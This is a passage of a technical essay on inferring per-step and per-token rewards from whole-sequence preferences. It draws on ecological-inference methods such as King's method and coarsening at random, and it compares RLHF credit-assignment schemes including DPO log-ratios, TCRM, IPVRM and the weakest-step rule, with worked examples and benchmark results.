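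In one simulation, accounting for common causes reduced error much more than getting the shape of the distribution right. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, generated 1,000 datasets from the distribution that King's method assumes, but let covariates influence both how groups voted and where they lived. Without the covariates, the typical error was 5.1 percentage points for King's method and 5.4 for Goodman's regression, and King's 95% intervals contained the truth only 22% of the time. Including the covariates reduced the errors to 1.6 and 1.4 points.

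Estimates checked against real records also exaggerated the difference between groups in two applications. North Carolina's voter files show each person's race and party, so Kuriwaki and McCartan could check estimates from 2,465 precincts. In those files, 73.8% of Black and 19.5% of White registrants were Democrats, a gap of 54 points, but King's method estimated a gap of 72 points. Black registrants were more Democratic in precincts with many Black residents than elsewhere, and the method extrapolated from those precincts to all Black registrants. In the second application, the methods tended to underestimate how many people vote for different parties in presidential and congressional races, because such voting is least common in lopsided precincts.

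To use King's method on steps, an analyst would need actual totals, a fixed range for step rewards, and the assumption that a solution's share of checks is unrelated to the average reward of its checks or of its other steps. Given exact data from either world, the method would return world 1, because 0.8 and 0.2 is the only pair that fits every solution.

### Adding covariates

Constancy may hold within sets of similar areas even if it fails overall. Let $B$ be a group's average in an area, $X$ the area's make-up, $N$ its population and $Z$ its covariates. Kuriwaki and McCartan's condition, coarsening at random, is

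$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid Z, X, N] = \mathbb{E}[B \mid Z].$$

Among areas with the same covariates, an area's make-up and size must not help predict how the group behaves. If this holds and make-up varies enough, the totals identify the group's overall average. The expected result is then linear in the shares, with coefficients that depend on the covariates, so the regression should multiply each share by each covariate, not just add the covariates as extra terms.

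The corresponding assumption is that, among responses with the same recorded features, the average reward of a check doesn't depend on the number of checks or the length of the response. Preference data automatically control for the prompt, because raters compare answers to the same prompt. But some of those answers can still come from better attempts than others.

Suppose, in a variant of world 2, that weak solvers write steps worth 0.32 and make 20% of them checks, while strong solvers write steps worth 0.5 and make half of them checks. A step's type does not affect its reward, but a regression that ignores skill still gives checks an advantage of $(0.5-0.32)/(0.5-0.2)=0.6$. If the share of checks varies among solvers of equal skill, a regression that includes skill gives the correct advantage of 0. In this variant, unlike the one with announced plans, inserting more checks without improving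 the solver would not raise the total.

If skill exactly determines the share of checks, however, controlling for skill leaves no variation to estimate from. The mix must still vary after the analysis accounts for the covariates, a requirement McCartan and Kuriwaki call positivity. Kuriwaki and McCartan illustrate the conflict with the segregationist George Wallace's 1968 presidential campaign. In North Carolina, Wallace did better in counties with more Black residents, although a survey across the former Confederate states found that only 0.3% of Black voters supported him. His extra support in those counties probably came from white voters. Controlling for the share of each county's people who were enslaved in 1860 would make the condition more believable, but that share nearly determines the Black share of the population today, which the analysis needs to vary.

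Estimates are also fragile when they rely on extrapolation. The coefficient for checks is the predicted average reward in a solution made up only of checks, and few such solutions exist. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which the regression was accurate to within a percentage point. Adding one precinct, where the group being studied made up 90% of voters and behaved differently, moved the estimate by more than 40 points. In a regression on step types, one unusual response made up almost entirely of checks could move the estimate for checks in the same way.

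Good covariates can greatly reduce the error. McCartan and Kuriwaki estimated Republican registration by race in 1,759 Miami precincts, where the true figures are public. Without covariates, the estimates for White and Hispanic registrants were each 9 points too high, and those for Black and Asian registrants were negative. A flexible model with 16 numerical covariates and local indicators reduced the errors for White, Hispanic and Black registrants to 2, 0.4 and 2.5 points. It helped that the analysts knew what to measure, since Cuban Americans are more Republican than other Hispanic voters. In North Carolina, adding covariates reduced the error in the racial gap by only 6 points.

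### How strong a missing covariate would have to be

An analyst can never be sure of having recorded every relevant feature. McCartan and Kuriwaki therefore adapt a sensitivity analysis from causal inference, which bounds the error that an omitted variable could cause:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \rho\, S\, C_\gamma\, C_\alpha .$$

$C_\gamma^2$ is the proportion of the unexplained variation in results that the omitted variable would explain. $C_\alpha$ increases, roughly, with how much of the remaining variation in make-up the variable would explain. The data determine the scale $S$, and $\rho$ is a correlation, so it is at most 1.

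They applied this to air pollution in 31,853 US postal areas. They estimated that, among people in households earning less than $20,000, non-White residents were exposed to 2 micrograms per cubic metre more fine-particle pollution than White residents. An omitted variable could cancel the gap only if it exceeded about 3% on at least one of two measures of its strength. To judge whether that was likely, they left out each recorded covariate in turn. A missing variable as influential as education, poverty or population density would probably not reverse the result, but one as influential as geographic location easily could.

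An analyst studying responses could leave out the identity of the model that wrote them, then their length, then the topic. If an omitted variable as strong as the model's identity could produce a bias of 1, an estimated advantage of 0.6 for checks would deserve little trust. McCartan and Kuriwaki stress that the real omitted variable could be stronger than any of these benchmarks. They also offer a test of coarsening at random, which looks for curvature that the covariates don't explain, but they prefer the sensitivity analysis because the test can have little power and doesn't measure the size of the bias.

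### Bounds from the signs of associations

Elzayn and colleagues replace exact assumptions with assumptions about direction. They use two averages, each a covariance. The between-group association $\delta_B$ is positive if members of the group tend to have higher outcomes than other people in the same area. The within-group association $\delta_W$ is positive if people of the same group tend to have higher outcomes in areas where the group is more common. Let $D$ be the true difference between the two groups' overall averages, $D_{ER}$ the regression's estimate and $D_{NM}$ the neighbourhood model's. Then

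$$D_{ER}-D=\frac{\delta_W}{\mathrm{Var}(X_N)},\qquad D_{NM}-D=-\frac{\delta_B}{\mathrm{Var}(X)},\qquad D_{NM}=\gamma D_{ER},$$

where $X$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, $X_N$ is the group's share of the person's area, and $\gamma=\mathrm{Var}(X_N)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$ is less than 1 unless every area is completely segregated.

If both associations are positive, the regression overstates the difference and the neighbourhood model understates it. If both are negative, the errors are reversed. The true difference lies between the two estimates in either case, so an analyst can assume that the associations share a sign, which Elzayn and colleagues call contextual reinforcement, without knowing which sign it is. The figures for party registration in Los Angeles fit this pattern: the estimates were 6.5 and 30.4 points, and the true difference was 13.3.

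Their main example is Covid-19 vaccination by political party. They argue that local rules and social norms would amplify any difference between Republicans and Democrats in the same county, and health records for about a million people supported the assumption. The resulting bounds on the vaccination rate were 61% to 81% for Democrats and 33% to 56% for Republicans. The interval for the difference was about 67% narrower than the one from the method of bounds, and it excluded zero.

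If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the method of bounds puts the overall average for checks in the four ten-step solutions between 0.03 and 0.74 above the average for other steps. With contextual reinforcement, this difference, $D$, is between 0.35 (the neighbourhood estimate) and 0.6 (the regression estimate). World 2 lies at the lower end and world 1 at the upper end. These calculations are original. Even the narrower interval doesn't show that checks have higher rewards than other steps in the same solution, because $D$ is also higher when checks appear more often in better solutions.

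Reinforcement is plausible if careful solvers both check more and write better steps, provided that a check is worth at least as much as the steps around it. It fails if solvers check more when they are in trouble. Suppose checks earn 0.6 more than other steps in the same solution, but all steps are worse in solutions with many checks. If $x$ is the share of checks in a solution, let other steps earn $0.5-0.6x$ and checks $1.1-0.6x$. The mean reward is then 0.5 for every $x$, and both the regression and the neighbourhood model give a difference of 0. An analyst who assumed reinforcement would conclude that the overall averages are equal, although checks in the four solutions average 0.25 more. Robinson's immigrants show the reverse pattern, since they were less literate than their neighbours but lived in more literate places.

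Even when reinforcement holds, the bounds are narrow only if the mix of steps varies widely between responses. If checks make up 20% of steps on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between responses of equal length, then $\gamma = 0.05^2/(0.2\times0.8) \approx 0.016$. A regression estimate of 0.6 would then imply only that the true difference is between 0.01 and 0.6.

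## Find the assumption that divides the total among the steps

Goodman's regression gives a single estimate for each type of step because it assumes constant averages. Methods that score individual tokens also depend on assumptions, but these are often built into a formula or a training objective, where they are easy to miss. Comparisons of whole sequences leave one free number for every unfinished prefix, so any method that outputs one set of scores must set those numbers somehow. The worked examples below and the inferences from them are original, except where the text names a source. Most of the examples use the tree with four answers, where aa, ab, ba and bb have totals of 2, 0, 1 and 1. The comparisons cannot show which first token has the higher reward.

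### Dividing a finished score

The usual rule in RLHF leaves everything at the end:

$$r_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t<T, \qquad r_T = G(\tau).$$

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates assigning the whole reward to the last token with the question of whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. A reward model gives a correct answer beginning with "Yes" a score of 0.8. The end-of-sequence token receives all of it, and every other token receives zero. Few people would read those zeros as judgements of the other tokens. But readers can still misinterpret a log of per-token rewards, because developers usually add a penalty at each token for departing from the original model. The logged rewards then vary from token to token for reasons unrelated to the raters.

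Equal shares set $r_t = G(\tau)/T$, which is the neighbourhood model applied to a response. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use unequal shares based on attention. Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer, the standard type of language model, that set how much each token contributes to the model's representation of another. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights that the reward model's last layer puts on the response's tokens when it computes the score. It averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescales them to sum to 1, so that

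$$r_t = \alpha_t\, G(\tau).$$

Developers can also mix this rule with the one that assigns the whole reward to the last token, which keeps the total at $G(\tau)$. ABC assumes that a token's share of the reward equals its weight in this computation.

Equal shares and attention weights both divide the total of the finished answer. Under equal shares, the first token a earns 1 if the answer turns out to be aa and 0 if it turns out to be ab, although the prefix and the token are the same. So neither rule defines a per-step reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. Chan and colleagues prove that ABC is a form of potential shaping, but the potential in their proof is the part of the final score distributed so far. This is a function of the prefix only if the prefix determines how the answer will end, which is true when a model always picks its most likely next token but generally not when it samples.

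Both rules also give every token in an answer a reward of the same sign, since no share is negative. A false sentence therefore earns credit if the answer's total is positive. The total's sign is itself arbitrary, because comparisons determine the totals for each prompt only up to an added constant. Subtracting 3 from all four totals in the tree changes no preference, but it changes the reward for every token of aa from positive to negative.

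*SCAR* (2025) criticizes the reliance on the last layer, because much of the processing that influences the score happens in earlier layers. It instead uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and give each member of a group the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the group could form. If an answer has two parts that are worth 1 together, the first is worth $x$ alone, the second is worth $y$ alone, and an answer with neither is worth 0, then the first part receives $(1+x-y)/2$. Comparisons of complete answers do not reveal $x$ or $y$, so these have to come from the reward model's scores for incomplete text.

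### Sharing rewards between sequences

Another approach fits one reward function to many sequences at once. If the totals are known, the analyst chooses $r_\phi$ to minimize

$$\sum_{\tau}\Big(G(\tau)-\sum_t r_\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2,$$

which is called return decomposition, "return" being the reinforcement-learning term for a total. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, fit a similar function to rankings of generated texts, with each token's reward between 0 and 1.

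The assumption is that the same step in the same state earns the same reward in every sequence. It helps when sequences meet again after separating. Prefixes of text never do, but an analyst can treat different prefixes as one state. In the multiplication example, suppose that everything after the product depends only on the product itself. A solution that writes 408 at once and a solution that writes 398 and corrects it then reach the same state, and their remaining steps earn the same rewards. The difference between their totals is

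$$r(408)-\big[r(398)+r(\text{correction})\big].$$

Comparisons now determine how much reward the detour loses, but not how much of that loss belongs to the slip. Only the detour passes through the state after 398, so that state's potential can still take any value. Merging prefixes removes one free number for each state that disappears, but one remains for each unfinished state. Sharing states therefore reduces the possible ways to divide the total among the steps, but never to just one.

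The rest of the division depends on the neural network, which tends to give similar scores to similar prefixes. Which prefixes count as similar depends on its architecture and earlier training. Assuming that every step of the same type has the same reward is a much stronger form of sharing. It can determine the averages completely, but it risks aggregation bias.

### Differences in a running score

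RED, the method of Li and colleagues, applies an ordinary reward model $R$ to each partial answer and credits a token with the change:

$$r_t = R(s_{t+1}) - R(s_t).$$

The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, which leaves the score of the finished answer minus the score of the prompt alone. Li and colleagues describe these rewards as non-Markovian because each depends on two successive scores. But if the state is the prefix, both scores depend only on the prefix and the next token, so RED is ordinary potential shaping with the running score as the potential.

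Li and colleagues reason that a reward model naturally provides a cumulative evaluation at every token. But Nikulkov points out that standard training applies the loss only to the last token's output. In the small tree, a reward model might output 2 after a and 1 after b, or 1 after a and 2 after b. RED would favour a in the first case and b in the second, although the training loss would be the same in both.

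Nikulkov's modified training, temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM), adds two terms that constrain the running score. One penalizes the squared difference between the score of each prefix and the final score,

$$\big(R(s_t)-R(\tau)\big)^2,$$

while holding the final score fixed. This penalty is smallest, on average, when $R(s_t)$ equals the expected final score given the prefix. The other term pulls each score towards the next one, which it also holds fixed. Nikulkov shows that without this precaution each score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. Along an answer with only one possible continuation, the scores would then follow a straight line, and every token would receive an equal share.

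TCRM assumes that a step is worth the change in the expected final score. That expectation depends on how answers continue after the step, and Nikulkov notes that in offline training the continuations follow the distribution of the training data. In the small tree, if half the answers that begin with a continue with another a, the prefixes a and b both have an expected total of 1, so the first tokens tie. If only 10% do, the expected total after a is 0.2, and b scores 0.8 higher. If 90% do, it is 1.8, and a scores 0.8 higher. Nikulkov therefore warns that the score measures the expected outcome after continuation, not the intrinsic quality of the prefix.

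### DPO's log-ratios

The token score in DPO compares the probabilities of two language models:

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the same model before preference training. The setting $\beta$ controls how far $\pi$ may move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is separate from the raters' precision in earlier sections, which stays at 1. Training adjusts $\pi$ until the sums of these scores fit the comparisons, and the loss has no term for an individual token.

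The scores are nevertheless much less free than the sums suggest. After any prefix, the probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to 1, so

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}=1.$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* states this normalization for whole answers, as one condition per prompt. It proves that exactly one reward function in each equivalence class satisfies the condition, provided that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives every answer a positive probability. Since a language model writes one token at a time, the condition also holds at every prefix. This gives one equation for each unfinished prefix, so there are as many equations as free numbers.

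Solving the equations from the last prefix backwards gives each prefix a soft value,

$$U(s)=\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{G(\tau)/\beta}\mid s\big],$$

and each token the score

$$r(s_t,a_t)=U(s_{t+1})-U(s_t).$$

The soft value is an average of the totals of the answers that the reference model would write from that prefix, with extra weight on high totals. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that the sum of the log-ratios up to any step equals this kind of average of the model's final score. It also shows that the soft value approaches the ordinary mean as $\beta$ grows, and the best total still possible as $\beta$ shrinks towards 0.

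The table gives the values for the small tree with $\beta=1$ and two reference models. The first model gives both tokens a probability of 50% at every step. The second differs only after the token "a", where the probability of another "a" is 10%.

| | Coin-tossing reference | Second a rare after a |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value of the prompt | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| Soft value after a | 1.43 | 0.49 |
| Soft value after b | 1.00 | 1.00 |
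| Score of first token a | 0.19 | −0.28 |
| Score of first token b | −0.24 | 0.22 |
| Score of a after a | 0.57 | 1.51 |
| Score of b after a | −1.43 | −0.49 |
| Score of either token after b | 0 | 0 |

For example, the soft value after a is $\ln(0.5e^2+0.5)=1.43$ with the first reference and $\ln(0.1e^2+0.9)=0.49$ with the second. As the first token, a gets more credit than b in the left column and less in the right, although the totals and the raters' percentages are the same in both. It gets less credit than b when the reference model's probability of a second a is below $1/(1+e)$, or about 27%.

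Changing $\beta$ can also reverse the credit. With the second reference model, the soft value after b is 1 for every $\beta$, while the soft value after a is 0.93 at $\beta=0.5$ and 1.77 at $\beta=0.1$. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. In this tree, the first token a would be better at 0.1 and b would be better at 0.5.

The normalization also limits each token's score. Since no probability exceeds 1, the score is at most $-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$, so a token that the reference model already considers very likely can't score high, however much raters value it. With $\beta=0.1$, a token with a reference probability of 0.99 can score at most 0.001, while one with a reference probability of 0.001 can score up to 0.69.

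Raters may like a token even if its score is negative. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average score after any prefix, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, is zero or less. In the left column, it is −0.43 after a. They use this to explain why the implied rewards of preferred answers often fall during training when developers have first fine-tuned the reference model on those answers.

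### Does DPO assign credit?

Rafailov and colleagues' claim that DPO assigns credit rests partly on a theorem that log-ratios can represent any preferences that follow a Bradley-Terry model of token rewards. Their evidence about actual tokens is a few summaries with tokens coloured by score. Besides the invented salary, the trained model's scores highlighted two errors, a "busted knee" in a summary of a runner's post and an "iPhone" in a summary of a post about cameras. Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

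Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, call the local credits of such models "only weakly identified". Their main target is Implicit PRM, the method of Yuan and colleagues, which can fit the log-ratios to preferences or to labels that record whether the final answer was right. With outcome labels it sets

$$P(\text{right answer})=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

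where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Gao and colleagues object that many allocations of reward across tokens can satisfy the same constraint on the final outcome.

The two claims concern different data. Rafailov and colleagues' theorem is about preferences over all complete answers. If the fit is exact for every pair, the normalization leaves one possible score for each token, so the scores are identified in Basse and Bojinov's sense. But these scores are changes in soft value for a chosen $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$, not local rewards. Gao and colleagues describe training on particular finished responses, which constrains a sum. They don't define "weakly", and with complete data their point that many allocations are possible would not hold for log-ratios.

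With real data it does. Suppose raters in the small tree compare only aa with ba and prefer aa 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. Let $\beta=1$, and let the reference model choose a or b with equal probability at each step. The three trained models below all fit this comparison, and each model's probabilities add up to 1 at every prefix.

| Probability of first token a | Second a after a | Second a after b | First a's score minus first b's |
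|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.15 | −0.85 |

The learning algorithm determines how the gap is divided among the tokens. If the model had a separate parameter for each token after each prefix, gradient descent starting from the reference model would put about two thirds of the gap on the first token. A transformer would divide it differently because its parameters affect many contexts.

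Preference datasets with one pair of responses per prompt, such as the Anthropic dialogues, are closer to this example than to the full tree. If two responses of 100 tokens differ from the first token on, comparing them gives one equation for 200 token scores. The normalization constrains these scores little beyond setting an upper limit on each, because tokens that appear in neither response can take up the remaining probability.

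The theorems also hold for models that have learned nothing useful. Rafailov and colleagues note that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward function. Yuan and colleagues' result follows from the definition of the log-ratio, so it holds even for a randomly initialized network. It guarantees that the token scores are consistent with the model's own score for the whole answer, but that score may not match the raters' preferences.

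### Training the value of every prefix

Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but train it at every prefix. Their implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM) uses the average log-ratio so far,

$$\bar v(t)=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)},$$

and fits $\sigma(\bar v(t))$ at each token to the final outcome, right or wrong. The assumption is that the outcome of a sampled solution is a fair draw from the prospects of every prefix it passed through. It does not require every step of a successful solution to be correct.

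Gao and colleagues note that $\sigma(\bar v(t))$ would be the probability that the sampling policy succeeds from that prefix only if the samples were unfiltered and the loss unmodified. They balance right and wrong solutions and add a margin that pushes the two groups apart, so the result mainly separates good prefixes from bad ones. The success probability also changes with the policy, so they retrain the model on recent samples.

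The normalization can also conflict with outcome labels. On an easy problem, every plausible first token may leave a better than even chance of success, in which case $\bar v(1)$ should be positive for all of them. But the log-ratios cannot all be positive, because their average under the reference model is at most zero. With comparisons, this restriction was harmless because it only fixed the free constant for the prompt. Outcome labels leave no such constant because they fix the level of each total. The online version of IPVRM adds an offset based on the problem's success rate. Gao and colleagues introduce it to deal with unbalanced labels, but it also eases this conflict.

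In reinforcement learning, each token's signal is the change in the summed log-ratio, $t\,\bar v(t)-(t-1)\,\bar v(t-1)$. If a token leaves the average log-ratio $\bar v$ unchanged at $v$, its signal is $tv-(t-1)v=v$. Before any rescaling, a filler word therefore receives a positive signal in a promising solution and a negative signal in an unpromising one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is not a difference between two probabilities of success.

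### The aggregation rule

Most of the methods so far add up the step rewards. Yang and colleagues question this for text, because if rewards are positive, a longer answer tends to have a higher sum whatever its quality. They consider three replacements:

| Rule | Score of the sequence |
|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t r_t$ |
| Average | $\frac{C}{T}\sum_t r_t$ |
| Soft maximum | $C\kappa\log\sum_t e^{r_t/\kappa}$ |
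| Soft minimum | $-C\kappa\log\sum_t e^{-r_t/\kappa}$ |

$C$ is the average length of the texts being compared. As $\kappa$ shrinks, the soft versions approach $C$ times the true maximum or minimum. The maximum may suit a short prompt meant to steer a text classifier, because Yang and colleagues suggest that one key token can do more there than several mediocre ones. The soft versions still depend on length. If all $T$ steps have reward $r$, the soft maximum is $C(r+\kappa\log T)$, which rises with $T$, and the soft minimum is $C(r-\kappa\log T)$, which falls.

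Comparisons of whole answers cannot determine which rule is right. If the last tokens in the small tree have rewards of 2, 0, 1 and 1, the sum reproduces the totals when both first tokens have a reward of 0, the minimum when both have 5, and the maximum when both have −5. The average also reproduces them if the first tokens have a reward of 0 and the last tokens' rewards are doubled. Each rule can fit any set of totals because every answer has its own last step. Testing a rule therefore requires a further restriction on the step rewards, such as constancy.

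The choice also changes what we can infer about each step from a known total. If the total is the minimum of the step rewards, it is a lower bound on every step. If it is the maximum, it is an upper bound on every step. If it is the sum, it doesn't bound any of them.

Step scores are sometimes combined differently in training and in use. Yuan and colleagues train their model on summed log-ratios but rank complete solutions by the lowest step score. With the second reference model in the small tree, the lowest token score is −0.28 in aa and 0 in ba. Ranking by the lowest score would therefore put ba first, although raters prefer aa 73% of the time and the summed scores match that preference.

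### The weakest step decides

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, assume that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. This turns the problem into multiple-instance learning, in which labels belong to groups of items and a group is positive if any item in it is. The group is a solution, the items are its prefixes, and a prefix is positive if it contains an error. The model gives each prefix a probability of error $p_t$ and predicts the label of the solution by

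$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

With a small $\alpha$ this is close to the maximum, and with a large $\alpha$ it is close to the average.

With the plain maximum, the model soon learned to evaluate only the last prefix and gave all earlier ones a trivial value. This fits the labels perfectly because the last prefix contains the whole solution. The weighted version gives every prefix some influence. Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is small enough, the expected loss has a unique minimum at the true prefix labels, apart from prefixes that almost never occur.

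The true labels can have only a slightly lower loss than wrong ones. For a five-step solution whose first error is in step 3, with $\alpha=0.1$, the loss is about 0.00003 for the true labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and about 0.00018 for a model that flags only the last prefix. A larger $\alpha$ would widen the gap, but Jia, Fang and colleagues explain that it could also lead the model to misjudge correct prefixes that often appear in wrong solutions.

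Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that step labels can be identified under two conditions. The first is the weakest-step rule, which implies that a prefix with an error never occurs in a right solution. The second is that correct prefixes are not arbitrarily more common in wrong solutions than in right ones, which implies that a correct prefix sometimes occurs in a right solution. Under these conditions, a prefix is correct if and only if the sampling policy sometimes succeeds from it. Some rollout methods use the same label, marking a step as good if any sampled continuation reaches the right answer. Jia, Fang and colleagues criticize rollout labels for depending on what comes later, but under their own assumptions and with unlimited samples, the two kinds of label coincide.

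In the multiplication example, 30% of continuations recover from the slip 398, so the correct solutions that contain it would teach the model that it is not an error. Jia, Fang and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis and treat it separately. When the policy never solves a problem, even correct opening steps appear only in wrong solutions, so the model would learn to treat those steps as errors.

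### Token preferences inherited from the answer

*TokenRatio* applies the Bradley-Terry model to tokens. If raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, it treats this as a preference for the token of answer 1 over the token of answer 2 at each position $t$, with log-odds of

$$S(s_t^1,a_t^1)-S(s_t^2,a_t^2).$$

The score $S$ is either the $Q$-value or the advantage under the reference model. Raters compared whole answers rather than these pairs of tokens, so the method assumes that whatever made one answer better is reflected in every pair. The pairing is fragile because one extra word at the start of an answer shifts all the later pairs.

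When raters in the small tree compare an answer that starts with a to one that starts with b, they choose aa in 73% of its comparisons and ab in 27%. If aa and ab appear equally often, raters choose the a-answer half the time, and the two first tokens get the same score. If only 10% of the a-answers are aa, raters choose the a-answer 32% of the time, and b scores 0.78 higher than a. The first-token scores thus depend on the mix of answers the developer collected.

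*TokenRatio* multiplies the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities by a correction factor that depends only on the prefixes, because the tokens follow different prefixes and one prefix may already have better prospects. In one version, a small added network estimates the prefix values behind this factor, and no rater judged those values either.

### The assumptions compared

An analyst who knows which rule produced a set of step scores can use the table to see what to check.

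| Method | Assumption that divides the total | What would make its scores artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| All reward at the end | Only the last step earns anything | Reading the zeros, or penalties added in training, as judgements |
| Equal shares | All steps in a sequence contribute alike | Steps that differ in value; an arbitrary zero point for the total |
| Attention weights (ABC) | Attention in the last layer measures a token's share | Attention that does not track effects on the score; an arbitrary zero point |
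| Shapley values | The reward model scores incomplete text sensibly | A reward model trained only on complete answers |
| Return decomposition | The same step in the same state always earns the same reward | Merged states that differ in relevant ways; gaps filled by the network |
| Differences in running score (RED) | An ordinary reward model's score for a partial answer is meaningful | Training that constrained only the last output |
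| Expected final score (TCRM) | A step is worth the change in the expected score | Continuations in the data unlike those of the policy in question |
| Log-ratios (DPO, Implicit PRM) | Scores are normalized at every prefix for a chosen $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ | A ranking of steps that reverses with another $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ or $\beta$; sparse comparisons |
| Prefix values (IPVRM) | The final outcome is a fair draw from each prefix's prospects | A changed policy; credit for filler; easy problems that log-ratios cannot represent |
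| Weakest step | A solution is wrong exactly when some step is wrong | Corrected slips, lucky answers and problems the policy never solves |
| Inherited token preferences | The better answer is better at every position | Shifted pairings; an unrepresentative choice of answers |

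## Test the step scores against independent evidence

A good fit to whole-sequence comparisons can't show which of these step scores to trust, so an analyst needs other evidence. They can check whether the score of half a response predicts which complete response won, whether scores fall at the step people marked as the first mistake, and whether scores stay the same when the formatting, the reference model or the random seed changes. None of these checks measures the raters' per-step rewards directly, and in some cases the true rewards would fail them.

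### Predicting the winner from half a response

Nikulkov ran the half-response check on reward models built from seven base models: six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. He trained three reward models from each base model, all on the same preference pairs: an ordinary reward model; a TCRM model, which learns to predict the final score from every prefix; and an Implicit PRM, which scores tokens by log-ratios. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs in which each model scored the preferred response higher.

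| Base model | Ordinary, complete | Ordinary, half | TCRM, complete | TCRM, half | Implicit PRM, complete | Implicit PRM, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 48.0 | 84.2 | 63.5 | 78.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 52.3 | 86.5 | 57.6 | 79.8 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 50.4 | 89.7 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 52.0 | 90.4 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 60.1 | 93.6 | 88.7 | 83.4 | 79.7 |
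| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 60.1 | 93.6 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 51.1 | 92.5 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 79.8 |

The ordinary models picked the winner in 84% to 94% of pairs when given complete responses, but in only 48% to 60% when given halves. TCRM raised accuracy on halves to as much as 88.9% and barely reduced it on complete responses. The improvement on halves was 5 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 34 for Llama.

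Implicit PRM did surprisingly well on halves of responses, since its training loss has no term for them. A likely reason is that its log-ratios are normalized, which ties the summed score of a prefix to how well its continuations are likely to turn out. It was clearly worse than the other models on complete responses.

A good result on this test supports a claim about prefix values, which are not local rewards. In the tree with four answers, suppose the test shows only the first half of each answer. Scores that put all the reward on the last token can then only guess the winner, while scores that give each first token the best total still possible favour a. If 90% of the answers that begin with a are aa, the second set of scores picks the winner in 68% of comparisons between an a-answer and a b-answer. If only 10% are, it picks the winner in 32%. (The example is original.) The same step rewards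 can therefore perform above, at or below chance, depending on which responses are in the test set.

In Nikulkov's tests on several datasets, accuracy varied widely with the responses being scored. Given half of each response, a TCRM model trained on the Skywork preference data picked the winner in 84.6% of pairs from that dataset, 71.1% from UltraFeedback and 58.0% from Anthropic's dialogues. With complete responses, its accuracy was 92.1%, 75.4% and 62.6%. Nikulkov also checked whether the score of a prefix equals the expected final score. The errors shrank as responses went on, but they remained correlated with the scores, so the scores can't be exact expectations.

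Cutting each response at its midpoint also reveals its full length, which is twice the length of the half. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, a model could predict the preferred response partly from length. Cutting both responses after the same number of tokens would remove this clue.

A step score is the difference between two prefix scores, so it may be mostly noise even when the prefix scores are informative. Gao and colleagues tested this with IPVRM, their method of training every prefix on the final outcome. They truncated solutions from a 0.6-billion-parameter model at random points, added each of the five most likely next tokens, and had the model complete each of the 2,500 resulting branches once. The accumulated prefix score had some predictive power, with an AUC (the chance that a successful branch outranks a failed one) of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. But the change in score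 from the added token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. This result doesn't support the token scores, but one continuation per branch is too noisy a measure of a token's effect to show that they are worthless.

### Locating the first mistake

ProcessBench, a benchmark that Chujie Zheng and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution to a mathematics problem. It contains about 3,400 solutions written by language models: 400 to grade-school problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each to harder problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. People marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. They did not label later steps, whose correctness is hard to define once the reasoning depends on a mistake.

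A model must name exactly the step that people marked, or report no mistake if the solution has none. Let $a$ be its accuracy on solutions with a mistake and $b$ its accuracy on solutions without one. The benchmark's main score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

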